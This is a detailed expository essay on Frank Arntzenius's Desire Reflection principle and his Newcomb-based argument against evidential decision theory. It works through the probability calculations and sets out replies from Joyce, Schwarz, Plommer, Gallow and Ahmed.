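# Arntzenius's Desire Reflection argument against evidential decision theory

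## What does Desire Reflection demand, and why accept it?

Desire Reflection is a principle about how the desires a rational person has now should relate to the desires she expects to have later. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius formulated it in *No Regrets* (2007) to argue against evidential decision theory, one of the two main accounts of rational choice. He draws on Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien" for an informal rule he calls Piaf's maxim, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Desire Reflection is one version of that rule, stated as an equation. The argument relies on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about which evidential decision theory and its rival, causal decision theory, disagree.

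### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the usual version, in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. Arntzenius uses smaller sums, and in his version box B holds $1 for certain. Mary may take box A alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever is in them. A predictor has already guessed what she will do. He put $10 in box A if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

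| | $10 in box A | Box A empty |
|---|---|---|
| Mary takes A alone | $10 | $0 |
| Mary takes both | $11 | $1 |

Mary thinks the predictor is 90% reliable. Her credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) is 0.9 that A holds $10 given that she takes only A, and 0.9 that A is empty given that she takes both. She cares only about money, so each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only A in either column of the table, and nothing Mary does now can change which column she is in. But she estimates that nine in ten people who take only A leave with $10, while nine in ten who take both leave with $1.

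### Two ways of valuing an act

Both theories score an act by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by a probability and adding up the results. They differ over which probability to use, but it should depend on the act in some way. In the encyclopedia's example, a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to ignore that she is more likely to pass if she studies.

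Evidential decision theory corrects the mistake with conditional probabilities. The value of an act is

EU(act) = Σ Cr(O | act) × U(O),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, Cr(O | act) is the agent's credence in the outcome given that she performs the act, and U(O) is the outcome's utility. For Mary this gives

EU(A alone) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

EU(both) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.

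According to evidential decision theory, Mary should take only box A. The quantity the theory maximizes is often called news value, because it measures how good it would be to learn that one had performed an act. Learning that she had taken only A would be excellent news for Mary, since it would make her fairly confident of getting $10.

Causal decision theorists object that good news about a box is a different thing from a good effect on it. In the version that Arntzenius takes from David Lewis, the agent first lists the causal situations she might be in. A causal situation, K, is a full account of how outcomes depend causally on what she does. She works out the expected utility of the act within each one, and then averages those figures, using her credence in each situation as its weight:

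EU_K(act) = Σ Cr(O | act & K) × U(O)

CU(act) = Σ Cr(K) × EU_K(act).

The weights Cr(K) are unconditional, so they stay the same whichever act she is assessing. Mary's two causal situations are "there is $10 in box A" and "there is $0 in box A". Call her credence in the first p. Then

CU(A alone) = 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p

CU(both) = 11p + 1(1 − p) = 10p + 1.

Taking both boxes is worth exactly 1 more than taking one, whatever p is. If Mary is nearly sure that she will one-box, and so puts p at 0.9, taking one box is worth 9 and taking both is worth 10. If she puts p at 0.1, the values are 1 and 2.

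The evidential calculation gives the opposite result because it uses 0.9 as the chance of $10 for one act and 0.1 for the other. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, calls this a deep flaw because the agent compares her options from two contrary states of belief, at least one of which conflicts with what she actually thinks. An evidential decision theorist will reply that the shift is proper, since Mary's act is evidence about the box. Redoing the arithmetic will not settle this disagreement, so Arntzenius looks for a constraint on desire that has some appeal before anyone has chosen between the formulas. He models it on a constraint on belief.

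### From belief to desire

Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person's current credence in a proposition should match what she expects her later credence in it to be. Arntzenius calls this Belief Reflection and writes it as

Cr1(X) = E1(Cr2(X)).

Here Cr1 and Cr2 are her credences at an earlier and a later time, and E1 is the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is at the earlier time. Suppose she expects tomorrow's forecast to leave her either 0.8 or 0.4 confident of rain at the weekend, and thinks the two equally likely. Then she should be 0.6 confident now.

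Van Fraassen's own formula is a little stronger than Arntzenius's equation. Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection* (2009) that it requires a person to treat her future self as an expert, so on the supposition that her later credence in X will be r, her credence in X now should be r. Averaging over the possible values of r yields Arntzenius's equation, but the equation does not imply van Fraassen's formula, as Wolfgang Schwarz points out in the blog post *Desire Reflection* (2008).

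Desire Reflection puts desirability where Belief Reflection has credence:

Des1(X) = E1(Des2(X)).

Des1(X) is how desirable X is to the person at the earlier time, all things considered, and Des2(X) is how desirable it is to her later. Arntzenius deliberately says only that desirability is a number that tracks the strength of a desire. He wants to find out, among other things, whether it should follow the evidential or the causal formula.

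Desire Reflection allows a person's tastes to change. In Arntzenius's example, someone likes bananas better than oranges today and knows that tomorrow she will like oranges better. She satisfies the principle if she already wants an orange for tomorrow's lunch, but violates it if she now wants a banana for that lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for it. In the second case, she foresees that her desires about a single prospect will reverse.

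Comparing desires across times raises another difficulty, which does not arise for belief. A credence of 0.5 means the same on Monday as on Tuesday, but a desirability of 5 may not. If desirabilities at a time only represent the person's preferences at that time, then multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, gives numbers that represent her preferences just as well. There may then be no fact about whether she desires X exactly as much on Tuesday as she did on Monday. One could try to fix a common scale by holding that each complete possible world is equally desirable at all times. Arntzenius takes no side on this, and reads Desire Reflection as requiring that some permitted assignment of numbers, covering all times, satisfy the equation for every pair of an earlier and a later time.

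This concession does little to weaken his argument. Suppose Mary prefers X to Y today and knows that tomorrow, whatever happens in between, she will prefer Y to X. Rescaling may remove differences of degree, but it never changes the order of two options. On every permitted scale, then, X has the higher value today and Y has the higher expected value tomorrow, so the equation cannot be true of both.

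### The merchant at the juice stand

Arntzenius's first argument that a rational person should satisfy the equation is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent when she makes them but together leave her poorer with nothing in return. A merchant outside her front door supplies orange juice every morning unless she changes the order. Today she would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead two days from now. She also knows that tomorrow she will prefer juice for that same morning, again by 10 cents. The merchant can charge her 10 cents today to switch the order to coffee and another 10 cents tomorrow to switch it back. She then gets the juice she would have had anyway and has lost 20 cents.

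Arntzenius admits that she can foresee that she will switch back, and so refuse the first trade. He still thinks that something is wrong with her, and he compares her to a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If that person starts with A, a merchant can charge her to move to C, then to B, then back to A. That person can also refuse the first trade if she foresees the rest, but Arntzenius still finds such circular preferences deeply worrying.

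The money pump is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than it first seems, because a customer who foresees it loses no money. However, she avoids the loss only by refusing a switch that she thinks is worth the price when considered by itself. Whether this makes her irrational or just puts her in an awkward position is a matter of judgement, and Arntzenius's support for calling her irrational is the comparison with circular preferences.

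The corresponding argument about belief is that a bookmaker can construct a set of bets, some made now and some later, that guarantees a loss to anyone who violates van Fraassen's principle. Briggs denies that such a loss always exposes incoherent beliefs. In an example from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure she is about to take LSQ should obviously not become confident now that she can fly. The bookmaker can exploit people who expect to be deluded in this way, but only because they rightly distrust their future selves, a condition Briggs calls self-doubt.

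Briggs's remedy is to restrict the principle. It binds an agent who is certain that she will conditionalise on true evidence, which means that on learning something she will adopt the credences she already held conditional on it. For such an agent Belief Reflection is simply a consequence of the probability calculus. Let the possible pieces of evidence be I1, I2 and so on, exactly one of which she will learn. Her later credence in X will be Cr1(X | I1), or Cr1(X | I2), and so forth. The average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece of evidence, is

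Σ Cr1(I) × Cr1(X | I) = Cr1(X),

which is the credence she has already.

### The better-informed friend

Arntzenius restricts his own principle in much the same spirit. Weak Desire Reflection is the demand that conditionalising on evidence should not by itself bring about a violation of Desire Reflection. Joyce spells it out as a formula. If a person's later desires arise from her earlier ones through conditioning on evidence she acquires in between, then

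U1(act) = Σ prob1(U2(act) = x) × x,

so that the act's utility for her now is the average of the utilities it might have for her later, weighted by her present probabilities. The person who takes LSQ is outside its scope. So, for that matter, is the customer at the juice stand, if her change of mind owes nothing to anything she learns.

The weak principle therefore needs its own support, and Arntzenius argues for it with a story about a friend. The friend starts with exactly your credences and utilities, then learns something you do not know. He is allowed to tell you what to do, but not what he learned. Arntzenius says that surely you should follow his advice. A future self who differs from you only in having updated on new information is in the same position as the friend, so you should trust her assessment of your possible acts too. Since you do not yet know what she will have learned,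 the best you can do is average over the assessments she might give. Weak Desire Reflection requires your present desirabilities to equal that average.

The story is a good deal more persuasive because Arntzenius stipulates that the friend shares your tastes and reasons well. Otherwise, the friend might recommend what suits him or misuse what he knows. The argument is strongest when every possible friend would give the same advice. You then need neither an average nor an actual friend, because you already know what he would tell you.

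Defenders of two-boxing often tell a version of the story in which the friend has looked inside the opaque box. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, connects the reasoning behind this story to trading arguments. Suppose you choose between two options, then learn the answer to some question, and may then change your choice for a small fee. If you prefer one option now but would prefer the other whatever the answer, the plan you like best is to choose the first and keep it. You can't carry out that plan, because you will pay to switch. Unlike in the juice stand case, your preference reverses only because you gain information. Robert Williams objects to the friend argument in the blog post *Regrets?* (2009), saying that the same reasoning would sound just as compelling about what to hope for as about what to do.

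Even the weak principle lets foreseen regret influence present choice. In Joyce's example, you are about to eat a bhut jolokia pepper when an expert tells you that you will deeply regret it, because you will then discover how hot it is. Knowing this makes eating the pepper less desirable now. Joyce accepts Weak Desire Reflection but rejects the broader maxim that you may never choose what you know you will regret. Joyce thinks a foreseen regret counts only to the extent that it changes the act's expected utility now.

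Arntzenius needs only the weak form of Desire Reflection for his case against evidential decision theory. He can leave open what a person should do if she expects her tastes to change or her mind to fail, since his case depends on neither. Mary values dollars equally throughout. In his first version of the story, she comes to doubt her memory of which choice she made, but he notes that this is not crucial. She could instead be unsure of her act all along and learn only what the boxes contain. He argues that even then, evidential decision theory commits her to a foreseeable reversal.

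## How does evidential decision theory violate the principle, and is causal decision theory free of regret?

Arntzenius produces the reversal by changing the timing of Newcomb's problem. Mary types her choice into a computer, and an hour later a game-master reads it, opens the box or boxes she picked and gives her the money. During that hour she looks inside both boxes, at which point she does not fully trust her memory of what she typed.

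If she sees that box A is empty, the evidential formula assigns 0 to having typed "A alone" and 1 to having typed "both". If she sees $10 in box A, it assigns 10 and 11. She can therefore work out before she types that she will rank "both" higher whatever she sees. Yet at that point the same formula assigns 9 to taking A alone and 2 to taking both. Her values change only because she updates on evidence, so she violates Weak Desire Reflection.

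### Forgetting and past acts

The story needs Mary to be unsure what she typed, even though her shaky memory looks like a weak point, because forgetting can upset a person's credences for reasons unrelated to decision theory. The evidential formula uses credences conditional on an act, so if Mary were certain that she had typed "A alone", she would have no credence in "both" to conditionalise on.

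Besides the version in which Mary is unsure of her act all along, Arntzenius offers one in which someone else chooses. Mary shares a bank account with Rosie, so she cares which boxes Rosie took, but she does not know which. When Mary sees the contents, her preference about Rosie's act reverses, just as her preference about her own did. Robert Williams's version in *Regrets?* also needs no memory loss between the two times. You faced the boxes yesterday, have no idea what you did, and will hear at breakfast how much money the boxes held. You hope that you one-boxed until you hear the amount, and then you hope that you two-boxed.

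Another objection is that a past act has no expected utility, because there is nothing left to decide. Arntzenius replies that Mary still has credences and utilities after typing, so the formula still yields numbers, even if we prefer to read them as the values of news about her act. He adds that there are also possible cases in which the evidence arrives before the act. He avoids them because anyone who has already seen the contents will take both boxes on either theory, so the example would no longer separate the two. Allowing the numbers to be read as news values concedes more than he suggests, because evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether the value of such news should guide choice.

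### Why the averages differ

Mary's expected later values depend on what she thinks she will see. Let p be her credence that she one-boxes. Her credence that box A holds $10 is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p, and her expected later values are

E(later value of A alone) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

E(later value of both) = 1 + 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 2 + 8p.

Mary's present evidential values are 9 for taking A alone and 2 for taking both. The first matches its expected later value only if she is certain that she will take A alone (p = 1), and the second only if she is certain that she will take both (p = 0), so no credence about her own act satisfies the principle. In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz considers a Mary who is fairly certain that she will take A alone. She values taking both at 2 now but expects to value it at about 10 later.

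The source of the mismatch is a difference between plain credences and conditional ones. Mary's plain credences satisfy Belief Reflection because she conditionalises, but Arntzenius points out that her credence in an outcome given an act need not match its expected later value. Where I ranges over the things she might learn, the average of her later conditional credences is

Σ Cr(I) × Cr(O | act & I),

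while her present conditional credence is

Cr(O | act) = Σ Cr(I | act) × Cr(O | act & I).

The two sums differ only in their weights, Cr(I) and Cr(I | act). If an evidential decision theorist's act is no evidence about what she will learn, these weights are equal, so the sums agree and she satisfies the principle. In Newcomb's problem, her act is strong evidence about what she will see in box A. Suppose p is 0.5. Mary's current credence that she gets $11, given that she takes both boxes, is 0.1. After she looks, this conditional credence will be either 1 or 0, and she thinks the two equally likely, so its expected value is 0.5.

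Mary's evidence reveals the causal situation, K. Once she knows K, the evidential value of an act is its expected utility in K. The average of her later evidential values is therefore Σ Cr(K) × EU_K(act), which is the act's causal utility now. Mary's causal values before she looks are 1 + 8p and 2 + 8p. An evidential decision theorist who expects to learn the causal situation therefore expects to have, on average, the values that a causal decision theorist already has, so one could object that the principle assumes causal decision theory from the start.

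### The proof for causal decision theory

Suppose that an act and a causal situation together always fix the outcome, as they do in Newcomb's problem. New evidence then cannot change how good an act is within a given causal situation. It can only change the agent's credences about which situation she is in. If she learns I, the causal utility of an act becomes

CU_I(act) = Σ Cr(K | I) × EU_K(act).

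Averaging over everything she might learn gives

Σ Cr(I) × CU_I(act) = Σ EU_K(act) × [Σ Cr(I) × Cr(K | I)],

where the outer sum on the right runs over the causal situations and the sum in brackets over the possible evidence. The bracket equals Cr(K), so the right-hand side is CU(act), and Weak Desire Reflection holds.

It holds even if the evidence concerns the agent's own choice. Suppose Mary learns only which act she performed. If she one-boxed, her causal values become 9 for A alone and 10 for both. If she two-boxed, they become 1 and 2. Weighted by p and 1 − p, these values again average to 1 + 8p and 2 + 8p.

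Schwarz proposes a related principle, General Preference Reflection, according to which you should prefer A to B now if you prefer A to B on every possible answer to some question. He thinks that evidential decision theory violates it in Newcomb's problem, and remarks that it would be good to have a proof that causal decision theory satisfies it. The same averaging as before gives a proof when act and causal situation fix the outcome. If CU_I(A) is greater than CU_I(B) for every answer I that the agent thinks possible, then the weighted average of the first, CU(A), is greater than the weighted average of the second, CU(B).

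However, the proof relies only on the unconditional weights, not on anything causal about K, so a theory can satisfy Weak Desire Reflection and still give terrible advice. In Arntzenius's example, Harry is 90% confident that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox and must make one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. If Harry divides the possibilities into "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", the bets have expected values of $0.70 and −$0.70, and he sensibly backs the Yankees. If he divides them into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is better by $1 in each case, so he backs the Red Sox. Causal decision theory excludes the second division because Harry's choice of bet affects whether he wins it. Satisfying the principle therefore does little to support a theory, even though violating it may count against one.

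If outcomes are chancy, so that act and causal situation together fix only their probabilities, the proof of Weak Desire Reflection also has to be restricted to evidence the agent could get before she acts. Arntzenius appeals here to the Principal Principle, the rule that a person's credences should match what she takes the objective chances to be. If she knows the chance of an outcome given her act and the causal situation, learning more about the world up to the moment of acting should not change her credence in that outcome, given the same act and situation.

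Causal decision theory can violate Desire Reflection when the evidence comes after the act, because that evidence may reveal how a chance process turned out. Imagine a lever that pays $10 with a probability of one half if you pull it, and nothing if you don't. Pulling it has a causal utility of 5. Suppose you are 50% confident that you pulled it, and are about to learn only whether you received $10. If you learn that you did, which you are 25% confident will happen, you will value having pulled the lever at 10. Otherwise you will value it at 0. The expected later value is therefore 2.5, half the present value. Restricting the principle to evidence from before the act is tolerable for a decision theory, since nobody can use later evidence to decide whether to act.

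### Psycho Johnny

Arntzenius argues that causal decision theorists also have some foreseeable regrets, and adapts a case from the philosopher Andy Egan to show it. Johnny has a button that will kill all psychos. He would like them dead, but he does not want to die. Pushing the button is worth −100 to him if he is a psycho and 10 if he is not, and not pushing is worth 0 either way. His credence that he is a psycho is 0.01, but he thinks that hardly anyone except a psycho would push. His credence that he is a psycho is therefore 0.9 given that he pushes, and 0 given that he does not.

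The causal situations are "Johnny is a psycho" and "Johnny is not a psycho", so

CU(push) = 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9.

That is better than 0, and Johnny decides to push. Once he is sure that he will, though, his credence that he is a psycho rises to 0.9, and

CU(push) = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89.

(Arntzenius's paper gives −80, which is an arithmetic error.) Johnny now wishes he had decided against pushing. If he decides against it, he becomes certain that he is not a psycho, so pushing is worth 10 and he regrets that decision instead. Johnny can foresee this, so he breaks Piaf's maxim whatever he decides.

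Arntzenius objects to the instability of the decision. The ordinary Newcomb problem has no such instability, since taking both boxes still looks better by $1 after Mary has settled on it. Arntzenius does not claim to have a strong intuition that pushing is wrong, and a causal decision theorist could well reply that pushing is only evidence of being a psycho, as one-boxing is only evidence of a full box.

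Johnny nevertheless satisfies Weak Desire Reflection. His starting credences imply a 1 in 90 chance that he will push, so the expected later value of pushing is (1/90) × (−89) + (89/90) × 10 = 8.9, which is also its present value. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, warns against conflating the two complaints because Arntzenius's charge of instability uses the notion of regret but not Weak Desire Reflection. Mary knows which act she will later prefer, whereas Johnny knows only that he will later prefer whichever act he did not choose.

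Evidential decision theory handles Johnny's case rather well. Its formula assigns −89 to pushing from the start and 0 to not pushing, and deciding not to push gives him no reason to revise either value. Arntzenius grants this in a footnote, provided that Johnny learns nothing from deliberating except what he will do, and that his credences conditional on the rejected act remain well defined.

### Deliberational decision theory

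Arntzenius's remedy, which he takes largely from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is to let Johnny decide gradually. When Johnny finds that pushing looks better, he raises his credence that he will push, but not to certainty. That makes him more confident that he is a psycho, so he recalculates and adjusts again, until applying his rule no longer changes anything. If x is his credence that he will push, his credence that he is a psycho is 0.9x, and pushing is worth 10 − 99x.

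| Credence that he will push | Credence that he is a psycho | Causal utility of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/90 | 0.01 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 5.05 |
| 10/99 | 1/11 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.135 | −4.85 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −89 |

Below 10/99 he has reason to become more confident that he will push, and above it he has reason to become less so. At 10/99 both acts are worth 0 and he can stop. (The paper prints the equilibrium as 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psycho, but at those credences pushing would still be worth 1.)

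Arntzenius calls this deliberational decision theory. In this theory, a rational person's credences in her own acts are in equilibrium at the end of her deliberation. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many acts and situations and the rule for revising credences is continuous. If there are several equilibria, an ideally rational person is in one whose utility is at least as high as that of any other. Arntzenius regards the step-by-step account of deliberation as a dispensable aid, since an ideal agent would have the right credences from the start.

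Arntzenius calls the final state a mixed decision. In game theory, the term usually means choosing to perform each act with a certain probability, but he uses it to mean having certain credences about what one will do. He rejects the usual reading because people seldom have a chance device to make the choice for them, and someone who did would face a different problem, with infinitely many settings to choose from. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, contrasts this use of credences with the view that indecision is a distinctive mental state from which an unconscious chancy process selects the act. On Arntzenius's view, decision theory evaluates credences and does not determine whether Johnny should push. He admits that this is odd, but accepts it because it removes the instability and links decision theory to the equilibria of game theory.

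Plommer argues that it does not remove the regret. Arntzenius has to assume that a mixed decision is worth the weighted average of its component acts, as they stand at equilibrium, and that average is 0. Plommer compares this to a bet about two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. You must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Each of those bets would be fair by itself, but under this arrangement you always lose. Johnny's mixed decision has the same defect, because he will mostly push in just those cases where he is a psycho. Weighting each act by its value given that he actually performs it, as Plommer does, gives

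(10/99) × (−89) + (89/99) × 0 ≈ −8.99,

which is worse than the 0 he expects from either plain act. One could object that a mental coin toss would break the link between pushing and being a psycho. Plommer answers that the case stipulates the link, so Johnny cannot consistently believe that he has such a coin.

Arntzenius could reply that a mixed decision, in his sense, is not something Johnny performs, and so is not an alternative to pushing or refraining. But Johnny must still do one or the other. When he finds out which, he will wish he had done the opposite, so deliberational decision theory only delays his regret.

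In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow also proves that, given some modest assumptions, a theory cannot satisfy the Sure Thing Principle if its verdicts do not vary with the agent's credences about her own act. Gallow counts Arntzenius's amended theory among these, while standard causal decision theory satisfies the principle. The principle says that if two acts are equally rational supposing that E is false, and your choice has no influence on E, you may rank them by supposing that E is true. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $1 in whichever of two boxes you will not pick, except that one time in ten he puts it in the left box regardless. In the exceptional case the left box is better, and otherwise the two are equally good, so by the Sure Thing Principle you should prefer the left one. At equilibrium, however, you have a credence of 5/9 that you will pick left and 4/9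 that you will pick right, and both choices count as rational. Arntzenius can escape the result by insisting that he does not rank acts, but then his theory offers no guidance about which box to open.

### Joyce's reply

Joyce thinks that causal decision theory needs no such repair. He discusses another of Egan's examples, in which an assassin may have a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but ruins the aim, and the same reasoning applies to Johnny. Causal decision theorists should act on their current expected utilities only after considering all the freely available evidence about what their acts would cause. A blackjack player who can freely look at her second card should do so before asking for another. Johnny's figure of 8.9 is similarly premature, because he has not yet considered the evidence provided by his own inclination to push the button. Once he has, he arrives at the equilibrium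 credences, and Joyce holds that he may then either push or refrain.

He will regret either act. To explain why this does not matter, Joyce distinguishes two principles that Piaf's maxim might express. No Regrets-I forbids any act that you know you will rank below some alternative once you have more evidence about its effects. No Regrets-II forbids such an act only if foreseeing the regret already makes its expected utility lower than an alternative's, as with the hot pepper. Joyce argues that Weak Desire Reflection supports nothing stronger than No Regrets-II.

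At equilibrium, Johnny has a credence of 10/99 that he will come to value pushing at −89 and a credence of 89/99 that he will come to value it at 10. Weighted by these credences, the values average to 0, which is the value he already assigns to pushing. That value therefore already accounts for his possible regrets, and lowering it again because he would regret pushing would be what Joyce calls double counting. Johnny also isn't sure that the regret would be warranted, meaning that he would still have it if he knew all the relevant facts. Regret about pushing is warranted only if he is a psycho, which he thinks has a probability of 1/11. Regret about not pushing is warranted if he isn't, which has a probability of 10/11, but that mistake is only a tenth as bad.

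Gallow finds this sort of permission hard to accept, because it disappears as soon as the agent uses it. Johnny may push, but once he is certain that he is pushing, he learns that it is the wrong thing to do. Joyce would reply that Johnny can have that information only after he has irrevocably decided, when it is too late to use it. Plommer tentatively sides with Joyce about the plain acts, but not about the mixed act, which Joyce also permits and which Plommer calculates to be worse than both. Plommer argues that if every option brings regret, then avoiding regret cannot be a requirement, because nobody is obliged to do the impossible.

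Mary's situation is different because she can avoid her reversal by preferring both boxes from the start. If Joyce is right about Johnny, the argument against evidential decision theory cannot rely on Piaf's maxim and must rest on Weak Desire Reflection alone.

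## Must a rational agent satisfy Desire Reflection?

Schwarz's main case against the principle involves a lottery and no predictor. In *Desire Reflection*, he imagines that Mary can buy a ticket for $1, which would give her a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy it, an administrative error still gives her a 0.01% chance of winning. Buying has a news value of 0.5 × 999 + 0.5 × (−1) = 499, and not buying has a news value of 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.10, so she should obviously buy.

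Later, Mary has forgotten what she did, or never knew because someone else decided for her, and she learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, the better news is now that she didn't pay. If she won, for example, not paying means she has $1,000 instead of $999. She could foresee all this, so if she is confident that she will buy, she values not buying at 10 cents now but expects to value it at about $500 later. Schwarz finds no mistake in her attitudes or her decision, and concludes that rationality does not require Desire Reflection.

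### Why news value reverses

The reversal has the same source as Mary's in Newcomb's problem. The news value of not buying depends on her credence that she wins given that she doesn't buy, which is 0.0001. Desire Reflection instead uses her unconditional credence in winning, which is close to 0.5 if she expects to buy. Buying was good news only because it raised her credence in winning. Once she knows the result of the draw, it no longer does, and she would rather not have paid the cost.

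Schwarz credits Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book-length defence of evidential decision theory, with another counterexample. The counterexample relies on Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives figures for 52 patients that can illustrate the point.

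| Recovered | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Suppose you care about one of these patients, but don't know the patient's sex or whether the patient had the treatment. Recovery is worth 100 to you, and the treatment costs 1. The news that the patient was untreated is then worth 50, and the news that the patient was treated is worth 49. If you learn that the patient is a man, "treated" is worth 60.5 and "untreated" 57.1. If you learn that the patient is a woman, "treated" is worth 43.4 and "untreated" 40. So you now prefer to hear "untreated", even though you would prefer to hear "treated" after learning the patient's sex, whichever it is.

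Men recover more often than women with or without the treatment, and they make up 7 of the 12 untreated patients but only 13 of the 40 treated ones. The reversal could not occur if treatment and sex were uncorrelated. Learning that a patient was untreated is therefore good news partly because it is evidence that the patient is a man. This evidence does not help a doctor choose a treatment, since withholding the drug does not change the patient's sex.

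### The lottery with causal values

Suppose now that Mary values acts causally, and that there are facts about whether she would win if she bought a ticket and if she didn't. Her credence that she would win is 0.5 if she bought a ticket and 0.0001 if she didn't, and she treats the two facts as independent of each other and of her choice. If she is 50% confident that she bought a ticket, her causal values are as follows.

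| What Mary has learned | Buying | Not buying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 499 | 0.10 |
| She won | 998.90 | 0.30 |
| She lost | 332.32 | 0.03 |

If she won, it was almost certainly because she bought a ticket. If she lost, there is a two-in-three chance that she never bought one, in which case buying would have given her an even chance of $1,000. So she prefers buying whether she learns that she won or that she lost. If she were nearly certain that she had bought a ticket, learning that she lost would make her wish she hadn't. But learning that she won would still make her glad she had, so her preference never reverses on both answers.

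This result assumes that there are facts about how the draw would have gone. If causal situations fix only the chances, the causal formula gives the same reversal as the evidential one when Mary applies it after the draw. Given that she won, not buying is worth 1,000 and buying is worth 999. Arntzenius's restriction to evidence from before the act excludes this case, just as it excludes the lever case.

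Schwarz remarks in the 2008 post that he doesn't quite see why the Newcomb set-up is relevant to Arntzenius's argument. Restricting the principle to evidence available before the act suggests an answer. The predictor fills box A before Mary chooses, so she could in principle look inside it first, but she can't ordinarily learn the result of a lottery before deciding whether to enter. The lottery is a counterexample to Weak Desire Reflection as Arntzenius words it, because Mary's values change only through conditionalising. The restricted principle avoids this counterexample and is enough for his case against evidential decision theory.

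Schwarz proposes a replacement modelled on van Fraassen's original formula. On the supposition that Mary will later value an act at x, she should now value it at x. She will value not buying at 1,000 only if she wins, and winning without having bought a ticket is worth 1,000 to her now, so she satisfies this version. But an evidential decision theorist also satisfies it in Newcomb's problem. She will value taking both boxes at 11 only if box A holds $10, and taking both boxes when A holds $10 is worth 11 to her now. The replacement therefore handles the lottery case, but it no longer counts against one-boxing.

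### General Preference Reflection

By 2021 Schwarz had drawn a different lesson from such cases. He grants that General Preference Reflection is false if "you prefer A to B" means that you would rather learn A than B. But he intends it to mean that you regard A as more choiceworthy, and on that reading he still finds the principle highly plausible. The counterexamples then show only that news value and choiceworthiness differ.

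This formulation also avoids some of Arntzenius's difficulties. It compares two acts with each other, so it needs no common scale for desires at different times, and it applies only when every answer favours the same act. However, it doesn't by itself settle what makes an act choiceworthy. An evidential decision theorist thinks news value makes an act choiceworthy, and she needs some reason to think otherwise.

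In *Regrets?*, Robert Williams thinks that hope rationally violates reflection, and asks why the attitude that guides action should be any different. Schwarz's argument about switching fees partly answers this question, since reversing a hope costs nothing but reversing a choice may cost money. The answer is only partial because someone who foresees the reversal can act to avoid the fee, like the customer at the juice stand.

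### Armour and the time-traveller

Ahmed also offers a counterexample about choice, which Schwarz adapts. You can buy a suit of armour before tomorrow's battle or spend the money on booze. Armour would greatly increase your chance of surviving, and you value your life much more than a drink, so you should buy the armour. Before you do, a time-traveller tells you whether you will survive. Ahmed says you should then buy the booze whatever you hear, because armour is a waste of money if you are going to die and you don't need it if you are going to live.

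If Ahmed is right, General Preference Reflection is false, and it would be a mistake to follow advice just because you know a better-informed friend would give it.

Schwarz doesn't share the intuition. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the soldiers without armour die and a tenth of those with it, and that armour never kills anyone who would have lived without it. The time-traveller says that you will die, and you decide against armour. You should then be 80% confident that armour would have saved you, since (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8. Schwarz thinks you can't be content with that decision. But if you decide to buy armour instead, you will expect to die in it and wish you had bought the booze, so you are in the same unstable position as Johnny with his button.

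Now suppose she says that you will survive. If you are going without armour, you can happily keep the booze, provided that you don't care about injuries. If you are buying armour, there is about a 44% chance that the armour will be what saves you, since (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.44, so you can be content with that decision too. Neither report gives you a reason to prefer the booze whichever way you are inclined, so the case doesn't satisfy the condition that every report favour the same act.

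Schwarz suspects that intuitions about the armour will divide as they do over Newcomb's problem, in which case the example doesn't advance the debate. That seems right, but it also means that his reply won't persuade a committed one-boxer. Arntzenius could also answer that his proof assumes the agent learns nothing before acting about how later chance events will turn out. A time-traveller who tells her how they turn out violates this assumption, but looking inside box A doesn't.

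### Is the principle circular?

The objection that Desire Reflection presupposes causal decision theory is harder to answer. It rests on a point Schwarz traces to David Lewis, who observed that evidential and causal decision theory plausibly agree about an act's value once the agent knows the causal situation. An evidential decision theorist who expects to learn the causal situation can therefore satisfy Desire Reflection only if the values she assigns to acts already match those that causal decision theory assigns.

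This alone does not make the argument circular, since the premises of any valid argument rule out the denial of its conclusion. It would be circular if nobody had a reason to accept Desire Reflection without already accepting causal decision theory. The principle doesn't mention causes, and Harry can satisfy it while making his absurd bet on the Red Sox.

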